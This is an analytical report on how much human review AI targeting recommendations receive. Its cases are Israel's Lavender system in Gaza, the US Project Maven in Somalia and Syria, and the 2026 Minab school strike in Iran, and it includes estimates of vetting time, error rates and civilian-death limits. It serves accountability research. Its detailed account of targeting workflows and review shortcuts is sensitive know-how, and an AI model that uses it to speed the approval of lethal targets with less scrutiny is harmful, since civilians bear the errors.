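In December 2024, the Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems. It confirmed that Lavender scored people and that officers used the scores to produce targets. But it reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours.

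Two people said that at the start of the war, the army reduced the human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. An intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers in the army's Gaza division attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. That person considered halving the work acceptable in a war, but said that "sometimes they cut all the work".

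In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues judge that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders accepted. They cite only the Post's investigation, which supports them only in part. A minimum of three minutes contradicts the idea that officers routinely approved every target in seconds, but a check that only confirms the target's sex could easily take only twenty seconds. Most plausibly, practice varied between units and over time, and B. described one of the looser arrangements. Some of the Post's sources may also have spoken to Abraham, so the two reports may not be independent.

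Kahn and colleagues' argument about thresholds is better supported. Abraham's own sources said that the army had accepted a known error rate and attacked people with lower scores when targets ran short. A lower threshold sends more wrongly identified people to the reviewer, but the length of the check still matters because it limits how many of them the reviewer can remove.

### What a twenty-second check could catch

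B.'s account allows a rough estimate using the reviewer model from the start of this report. The voice check removed women, but B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved a phone that a militant had given to his son, an older brother or some other man. The check could not detect those cases, so the share of errors it caught (*d*) must have been below 0.5. If 10% of the list was wrong and the check removed no real militants, more than 5% of the approved targets were wrong.

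Women probably made up closer to 10% of the people whom Lavender wrongly marked. In that case, checking that each target was male would have reduced the error rate only from 10% to 9.1%, and on a list of 37,000, about 3,300 men would have passed the check by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure counts men wrongly marked rather than killed. The check could also have removed a real militant if his wife was using his phone.

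A different check might have caught more errors in the same time. An officer could have noticed in seconds that the phone had recently changed hands, if the file had shown it. The Post reported that analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, so at least some had the means to look further. A much longer review would still have missed other errors, because a file may contain nothing to show that a man left Hamas two years ago.

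Confirming the man's identity also did not establish where he was. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved with his family to another house before 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the building he had left. Two other families with children were inside.

In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after an assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this step for junior militants to save time. Without these checks, the army would have lacked the record it needed to learn how often the list was wrong.

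### Biased officers, an order, or permissive rules

Near-automatic approval in Gaza could have come from officers trusting Lavender too much, from an order to accept its list, or from rules that deliberately tolerated error and civilian deaths. All three may have contributed, but each needs a different remedy.

Some of the testimony fits automation bias. B. said that the system had "proven itself" and that officers relaxed their checks as it kept seeming right, which is how automation complacency develops. He also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and said that the machine's coldness "made it easier", which fits the idea of a moral buffer. The Post also found that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so the commanders could not adjust their trust accordingly.

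Yet the officers do not sound misled by the software. They knew its error rate and could name its typical mistakes. If superiors had told the officers not to verify targets, Jovchevski and colleagues would probably call the approvals misuse of the system rather than automation bias.

An order to accept the list would explain this better. According to Abraham's sources, the army asked them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order and did not require them to look at the evidence. If the Post's sources are right, the reduction from two pieces of intelligence to one was also a decision about the rules. The evidence for an order is incomplete. The army says its directives required the opposite, and neither investigation quotes a written instruction to accept the list. Local commanders may have allowed or tolerated shortcuts that the written rules prohibited.

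Permissive rules on civilian deaths probably contributed most to the number of people killed. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Previously it had permitted none for low-ranking targets. If the army bombed 1,000 homes, each strike killed five bystanders, and 10% of the strikes were aimed at a man who was not a militant, 5,100 civilians would die: 5,000 bystanders and 100 misidentified men. A reviewer who caught every misidentification would save 600 of them, or about 12%, but the other 4,500 would still die.

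Errors in the estimates of civilian harm made these limits even looser. According to Abraham's sources, the software took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents who had left the neighbourhood. If half the people have fled an area of ten houses with ten residents each, the software counts five people in every house. If the remaining 50 have gathered in five of the houses, each of those holds ten people but still qualifies for attack under a limit of five. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

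The Post described another method that compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby tower with the number of people estimated to live in the district. A building showed green if the estimated occupancy was 25% or less. An intelligence officer objected that this missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An officer who acts on a false green reading makes a commission error, but this unit was under orders to use the software.

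Several experts whom +972 Magazine interviewed after the Lavender report placed the responsibility on people. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch acknowledged problems with the technology but said the army's use of it was a matter of "human decisions". Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, argued that over-reliance on such systems gave the destruction an appearance of rationality.

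### Testimony and findings up to 2026

CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that the Israeli-made film *NAZA* draws on conversations with 24 military or intelligence whistleblowers. Four times as many witnesses as Abraham had in 2024 would be harder to dismiss as a few people complaining, but they too are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many are new or how many worked in the same unit.

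Some evidence of the Israeli military's use of AI comes from company records rather than anonymous soldiers. AP (2025) reviewed internal company data and found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the October attack. The figure does not distinguish between translating an intercepted call and selecting a person to kill, or measure how carefully anyone reviewed the results.

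Recent legal and political criticism has focused more on the system and its purpose than on inattentive officers. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On this view, the twenty-second approval was useful to the army even if it caught no errors, because it put a human decision on record for each strike.

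International proceedings have not settled the question. One issue in South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague, according to the Post, is whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb. Reuters' *UN inquiry says Israel kept committing genocide in Gaza after truce* (2026) reports that a UN commission of inquiry found in October 2026 that Israel had continued to commit genocide after the previous year's ceasefire. Israel dismissed the findings as part of a "misinformation campaign". Even a finding of genocide would not establish whether an officer approved a particular strike out of trust in Lavender, obedience or indifference.

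### Records that could separate the explanations

The army's dated orders would be the most direct evidence, because they would show who allowed officers to skip the intelligence check, for which targets, and at what score. If an order was responsible, rejections should have fallen abruptly across whole units on the day it took effect, whereas complacency should have reduced them gradually as officers gained confidence, and by different amounts for different officers.

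Investigators could test for automation bias more closely by searching review logs for files in which evidence against the nomination was on the screen, the rules required the officer to consider it, and there was time to do so. Frequent approvals of such files would be hard to explain without over-trust, unless officers had learned that their superiors punished or overruled refusals. Investigators would therefore also need records of what happened to officers who refused.

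B. said that the permitted number of civilian deaths fell from 15 to five after the first week of the war, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", and later rose again. Strike records from those weeks would show whether deaths per strike fell and rose with the limit. If they did while officers kept using the same software and voice check, the rules would account for more of the killing than the officers' trust in Lavender.

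## Project Maven and the goal of faster targeting decisions

Most of what outsiders know about the pace of approvals in Gaza comes from anonymous sources, but the US Army has been more open about the pace it wants. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope units using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, will make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack and which to dismiss. The attention each decision would get depends on how many people share the work and how much of it the software has already done.

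### From a video frame to an order to fire

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Contractors trained computer-vision models to pick out objects such as people and vehicles in images. The later Maven Smart System, built mostly by the American company Palantir, puts those detections on a map alongside other intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. American forces have since used the system in the 2026 war with Iran.

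When a model finds what looks like a rocket launcher in a drone's video, a yellow box appears around it and an analyst checks the label. If the analyst accepts it, the software passes the detection to the people who choose targets. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft or guns that could attack the launcher, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The strike request goes up the chain of command for approval, a unit fires, and analysts store their damage assessment in the same system. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

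Maven ranks weapons, a feature that Cummings and Guerlain left out of their Tomahawk prototype after students given misleading rankings did worse. A poor ranking may lead operators to waste a missile or use a bomb too large for the street, while an error in the yellow box can lead them to attack the wrong people.

Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviews Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project. In the military workflow she studied in 2023 and 2024, people took part at six points in the decision cycle. With Maven, computers were replacing them at three, and the human role at one was becoming supervisory. A person still made the final decision to strike, as the military says, but that person now depends on a machine for steps that other people used to perform.

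### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, refined the system in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco, who interviewed participants and watched one of the exercises in 2023, reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

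The comparison concerns efficiency, and Probasco does not give the number of targets, the error rates or the conditions under which the two teams worked. Practice targets also reveal little about whether a team would notice a family living next door to a real target. Kahn and colleagues cite her study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but she describes a hundredfold cut in staff for similar performance. A smaller team might spend as long on each target as before, with far fewer people looking at it.

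Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one targeting officer in the corps could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The quotation does not establish rubber-stamping, though it sounds like it, because accepting a label does not necessarily mean ordering a strike, and the quotation does not show how many of the labels were wrong.

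### How long each target gets

If *n* people review *N* targets an hour and do nothing else, each target gets 60*n*/*N* minutes of one person's attention. The last column of the table shows *N*/6, the number of people needed to give every target two separate five-minute checks.

| | Reviewers | Targets per hour | Time per target | People needed for two five-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer without Maven | 1 | 30 | 2 minutes | 5 |
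| Officer with Maven | 1 | 80 | 45 seconds | 14 |
| Army goal, if all 20 people review | 20 | 1,000 | 72 seconds | 167 |
| Army goal, if 5 of the 20 review | 5 | 1,000 | 18 seconds | 167 |

The last two rows are illustrations, because Probasco does not say that a single team of 20 would make all 1,000 decisions. If the Army split the work among ten such teams, each target could get 12 minutes.

Adding a second check requires either more staff or less time per check. If the same 20 people checked everything twice, the time for each check would fall from 72 seconds to 36. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer with 72 seconds catches 70% of them, letting 30 through. Two reviewers who each caught 70%, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would let nine through. But if the shorter time reduced each reviewer's catch rate to 45%, about 30 would get through, the same as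 with one reviewer.

The second check would also reject more valid targets if either reviewer could veto an attack. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 5% of the 900 valid targets, two reviewers would wrongly reject about 88, compared with 45 for one. The second check would help less if both reviewers relied on the same machine-written file, as Skitka's pairs relied on one aid.

According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures seem to describe the system's capacity rather than the number of targets people approved. If people spent ten minutes reviewing each target, the work would rise from 167 hours a day to 833, or from about 21 eight-hour shifts to 104. Manson warns that the process is becoming so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check.

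Real demand has sometimes been much lower. Kraus reports that in 2022, when the corps was using Maven to help Ukraine find Russian forces, it passed Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and as many as 267 on others. On the busiest day, twenty people working 12-hour shifts would have had an average of 54 minutes of staff time per target, though much of it would have gone into finding the target. Using Maven evidently does not require anyone to approve a target in seconds, because commanders choose how many targets to pursue and how many people to assign.

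### What the averages leave out

The Army's goal counts dismissals as well as attacks, and some dismissals may take almost no time, such as when an analyst sees at once that a "tank" is a shed. If 20 people dismissed 700 of 1,000 detections in ten seconds each, they would have about 3.6 minutes for each of the remaining 300, compared with an overall average of 72 seconds.

Other people may also have vetted a target beforehand. An officer who takes 45 seconds to approve an attack on an air base that analysts have studied for years is relying partly on their work. But the officer needs to know that this work is still valid. If the file is old and nobody has looked at the building recently, the earlier vetting could make a wrong target seem safer to attack than it is.

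The most important omission is clerical work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its first years, told an interviewer that people once spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that loose estimate held for the 2003 cell, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people whom Maven freed from all clerical work could then do a third as much human analysis as the cell, rather than a hundredth.

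The Bloomberg officer might have had more time to think with Maven. Suppose that, without it, copying coordinates and opening files took 90 of the 120 seconds per target, leaving 30 seconds for judgement. If Maven did the copying, the officer could use all 45 seconds per target for judgement at the higher rate, or two minutes at the original rate of 30 targets an hour. The software makes either choice possible, but a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour encourages commanders to use the time saved for more targets.

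CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The argument about clerical work makes this plausible, but CSIS cites no measurement of how many wrong nominations military staff caught at the old pace and at the new one. The military would need that comparison to establish the claim.

### The case for speed

A rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes. If approving a strike takes an hour, the launcher may have moved, and the people it was aimed at may be dead. The aircraft sent to strike it may also arrive over a place where only civilians remain. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes cases early in the Ukraine war where Ukrainian forces acted on something only seconds after Americans found it.

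Faster decisions and better detection can also protect soldiers. During an American raid in Somalia, one of Maven's models detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. If such a warning had to wait for a careful review, it could reach troops too late to help them.

Another reason to use the software is that there are too many images for analysts to review. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures. Even an unreliable detector could pick up something in footage that nobody would otherwise watch, such as children entering a building before a strike.

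Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team blamed delays to the project for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, said an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Better software might have helped in either case, but both claims are guesses. In Kabul, the military had already found and followed the car, and the fatal mistake was to believe that its driver was a terrorist. A model that detects cars more reliably does not solve that problem. The Patriot shootdowns also count against a team member's broader claim that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

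The benefits of faster decisions differ greatly between targets. A few extra seconds may matter when a missile launcher is preparing to fire, but a permanent headquarters will usually still be there hours later. A single goal for decisions per hour does not account for this difference in urgency.

### How often Maven was right

According to Bloomberg's 2024 figures, repeated in an article on the news-sharing site Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. Earlier versions were worse. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites figures from Manson's book showing that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%.

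CSIS writes that Maven's overall performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises, but it gives no accuracy rate, and the military does not appear to have published an updated one. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to the current software, and nobody outside the programme can say how much its accuracy has changed.

Even with a current figure of this kind, a reviewer would not know how far to trust a yellow box. For example, the software might find 60 of the 100 tanks in a group of 1,000 vehicles. If it also mislabels 2% of the other 900 vehicles as tanks, it will draw 18 false boxes, and 77% of all its boxes will be right. If it mislabels 10%, it will draw 90 false boxes, and only 40% of all its boxes will be right, even though it still finds 60% of the tanks.

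How analysts use the detections also matters, because the same software can improve a search or make it worse. If analysts and software each searched all the images, and their misses were unrelated, together they would find about 94% of tanks (1 − 0.16 × 0.40). If analysts looked only inside the software's boxes and recognised 84% of the real tanks there, they would find about 50% (0.60 × 0.84), far fewer than the 84% they would have found alone.

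Soldiers did not accept everything Maven showed them. In Somalia, the earliest detections flickered because the model judged each video frame separately, and analysts soon stopped using them. More than half of Maven's detections there were wrong, even after it had begun to prove useful, so the analysts' reluctance was reasonable and not algorithm aversion. Probasco later found that operators in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy. They also once noticed that changing weather had degraded an algorithm and worked with its developers to improve it.

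This is some of the best evidence of calibrated trust in a real targeting unit, but it comes from a corps that had helped develop the software and had engineers working beside its soldiers. A unit that receives the finished product may not notice a pattern of errors as quickly, and 45 seconds per target leaves little time to look for one.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, compares the alleged American strikes the group recorded in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the counts.

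| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 came from a higher death toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 (roughly nine of 64) to just over 1 in 5 (a little over 30 of 153), but with so few harmful strikes, that rise could easily be due to chance.

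Maven may have contributed to the larger number of strikes, because its purpose was to find more targets faster, but the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Donald Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks. Either change could have increased both strikes and civilian deaths even without AI.

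The date Maven arrived is also a weak indicator of which strikes used it. If operators disconnected the early software because it did not work, some strikes in the "after" period did not use it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so Airwars could not separate those strikes from the rest.

The casualty records also have limits. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. A change in how researchers collected reports could affect the comparison. The official figures are no better for making it. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command accepted responsibility for only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, in more than a decade of attacks in Somalia.

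Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this as a reply to people who present AI as a proven way to save civilians, but they cannot show that Maven made targeting less accurate or that officers trusted it too much. To test those claims, investigators would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, and to see what evidence each approving officer had.

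### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results.

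If Barakat's account is right, the strike killed civilians even though Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating the people inside as a threat. The public accounts don't indicate that the software had labelled them as fighters. The Americans might never have noticed the vehicle without Maven, however, so the detection may have been a necessary step towards the deaths.

Whether the commander also showed automation bias depends on what happened between the detection and the order. The commander may have looked at the video and seen movement that seemed hostile, or may have taken the alert itself as a sign of danger. One test is whether the commander would have fired if a human observer had reported the same vehicle in the same words. If so, the explanation would lie in fear of an approaching vehicle during a raid, or in the rules for firing on one. The public accounts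 do not say how much time the commander had, what the screen showed or why the commander gave the order.

Later cases have been little easier to reconstruct. After American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that Maven had helped to identify the targets. The military later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars, which identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" about AI's part in the strikes. Manson told Hendrix that Maven could improve accountability because the system tags every piece of data and lets investigators trace it. That would help only if the military kept those records for each strike and let someone examine them.

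## The Minab school strike and other AI-assisted errors in the 2026 Iran war

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After a month the total had reached 13,000, or about 430 a day, almost the same rate as Israel's attacks in the first five weeks of the war in Gaza. On the first day, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US databases listed the building as a military site, and Maven reportedly recommended attacking it.

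Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Accounts differ on what Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did in Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says it scanned and summarised documents.

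Staff could have vetted fixed sites months before the war and then needed only to confirm that nothing had changed. The Minab site had changed about ten years earlier.

### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, the Associated Press used satellite images, video and interviews to reconstruct the morning. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40. When the news reached the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. About ten minutes after he drove off, he heard the explosions.

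The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound that the school shared with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school. The Associated Press could not verify the number.

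Counts of the dead vary. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and estimates a total of 157 to 168. The UN mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a total of 168, but CNN reported the state figures as 168 children and 14 adults. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 dead in March. Airwars' 157 is the most reliable minimum because every person counted is named, but the true number may be higher because the explosions left many remains unrecognisable.

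### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. *AI in Iran* (Forecast International, 2026) cites a New York Times analysis of satellite images, which found that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that separate entrances, a playground and sports markings also appeared years before the attack. The American target database continued to list the building as a Guard facility.

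At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, The Decoder reports, citing the Los Angeles Times, but did so in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 a congressional watchdog pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Outdated target data was a problem well beyond this one school, and in Syria in the mid-2010s, some American data was 10 or 20 years old.

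The wrong label was therefore a human and clerical failure that carried over into Maven. Whether a reviewer could have spotted it depends partly on the imagery behind the strike, which was reportedly seven years old and so would date from about 2019. By then the fence had stood for at least three years, and the analyst recognised the changes that same year. If the analyst worked from similar images, a competent person could have seen from the strike imagery that the building was no longer part of the base. Other evidence was easier to find. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in a search of Iranian business listings.

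### The checks that failed or never took place

The Pentagon keeps a no-strike list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. The office was updating the list until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's size. The Intercept (2026) reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Pentagon's inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, according to an earlier article in The Intercept (2026). The cuts removed people whose job was to look for such errors, but they do not explain how the error began, because the list was already unreliable. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before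 the strike.

Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. Reviewers also normally check each planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice something odd can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. No public account establishes that anyone asked for this.

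In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that important military databases carried warnings that the information on some possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. Senior commanders overrode these warnings and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

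This could have seemed reasonable for each target and still been reckless across the whole list. Suppose 300 of the first 1,000 targets carried a warning, and three of those 300 buildings had become civilian sites. A commander who ignored any one warning would have a 99% chance of being right, but ignoring all of them would mean approving attacks on three civilian buildings. Spending ten minutes on a recent image of each flagged site would take 50 hours of staff time, or one working day for about six analysts.

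Time pressure is a weaker excuse for the Minab strike than for an air-defence crew's errors. The school could not move, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Commanders may have had reasons for haste that are still secret, but no publicly known reason explains why they could not recheck a fixed site on a decades-old list.

### Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's

Albergotti reported in Semafor on 18 March that people were to blame for the strike, not AI. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the compound had probably been on a list the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images, missed public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database. They said AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than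 people can.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. In their account, military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and Maven recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

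Both accounts begin with the same outdated record and differ mainly on what happened afterwards. Semafor's sources described how the US military usually handles a fixed target, and much of what they said about this one was inference. Bloomberg's sources were familiar with the inquiry, so their account of Maven's role deserves more weight. But investigators relied partly on interviews to learn what staff were thinking. Someone who approved the attack may find it easier to admit trusting the system than not looking, and investigators cannot reliably tell which happened from an interview alone.

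Software that compares images over time, or searches the web for a building's name, could well have found the school, so the claim that AI might have caught the error is plausible. But Maven was reportedly used differently that day, to turn a wrong record into a recommendation. Under the practice that Semafor's sources described, people would request an image comparison only after noticing an anomaly, so it could not help with a building that nobody suspected.

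The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg likewise described Maven as informing a human process. Knowing that a person made the decision explains very little about the Minab strike without also knowing which evidence that person had and whether they used it.

### Sorting the failures

| Failure | Best description |
|---|---|
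| Nobody corrected the entry after the building became a school | Bad data |
| The analyst's 2019 note did not reach the target database | Bad data |
| Commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old | Deliberate risk-taking |
| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | A staffing and command decision |
| Staff accepted Maven's recommendation despite evidence they could have checked | Commission error, if this happened |
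| Staff took the absence of an alert to mean that no school was there | Omission error, if this happened |

The evidence is stronger for the first four failures than for the last two. A careful reviewer who saw only the database entry and an unclear picture would probably have approved the target too. Such an approval would not be automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it. Their definition could apply if a clear image of the playground was on the reviewer's screen, or one click away, and the reviewer had time to look at it.

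Bloomberg reported excessive confidence in Maven, which makes a commission error likely somewhere in the process, but the report does not show how much difference the error made. Staff who distrusted Maven completely might have gone back to the official database and found the same wrong label. Only a check against a source outside the database, such as a recent photograph or an internet search, would have helped.

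Reviewers may also have made an omission error. This mistake was easier to catch than missing an unmarked clinic next to a real depot, because the software pointed directly at the school. The more serious omission would be if reviewers took the school's absence from an outdated no-strike list as confirmation that the building was military.

People overrode correct warnings from the databases, which is the opposite of automation bias. They reportedly did so for speed, so this was not algorithm aversion either. A general instruction to be more sceptical of computers would not have made commanders heed the warnings.

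The Pentagon could use its own records to narrow down the explanations. Maven's logs might show which images staff opened and how long they spent reviewing the site. Investigators could also look for other former military buildings on the first-day list and count how many the reviewers removed. If they removed most of them, the process was working and the school was an unlucky miss, but if they removed none, the review was close to rubber-stamping for this kind of error, whatever the cause.

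### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry when O'Connor wrote on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

Damage assessments in the first week indicated that the United States had hit the school. By Cohen's account, an officer from outside Central Command led a separate investigation and submitted an initial version in April, which Central Command then held. As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the third and most thorough stage of assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and blamed the delay on failures going back years. Cohen's sources said the agency could have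 done both at once.

Lawmakers publicly demanded the Pentagon's findings on the school strike in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. President Trump had said in the summer, "I don't think it was us", though he later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, went slightly further, testifying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

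The delay may have made further mistakes more likely. Cohen's sources said that Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran. Those commanders could not use the findings to judge how far to trust the target lists.

### The UN mission's findings

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its own conclusions in September. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission found that the United States had targeted the school building itself, and rejected the possibility that the missiles had hit it by accident during an attack on the neighbouring base. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

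Press accounts name two different crimes. EconoTimes quotes the mission's finding on the school as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Anzalone quotes a finding of an indiscriminate attack. The mission also examined a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, so Anzalone's quotation may refer to that strike.

Bloomberg also reports that the missiles hit their intended target, which the military had misidentified. On Coco's analysis, an officer who sincerely believed the building was a naval facility, not a school, would lack the intent that the International Criminal Court requires. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings come closer to recklessness, but that would probably not be enough for the court either. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases, so no trial is expected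 from this process.

### Central Command's changes

Central Command responded to the strike by using more AI. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also added more publicly available information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

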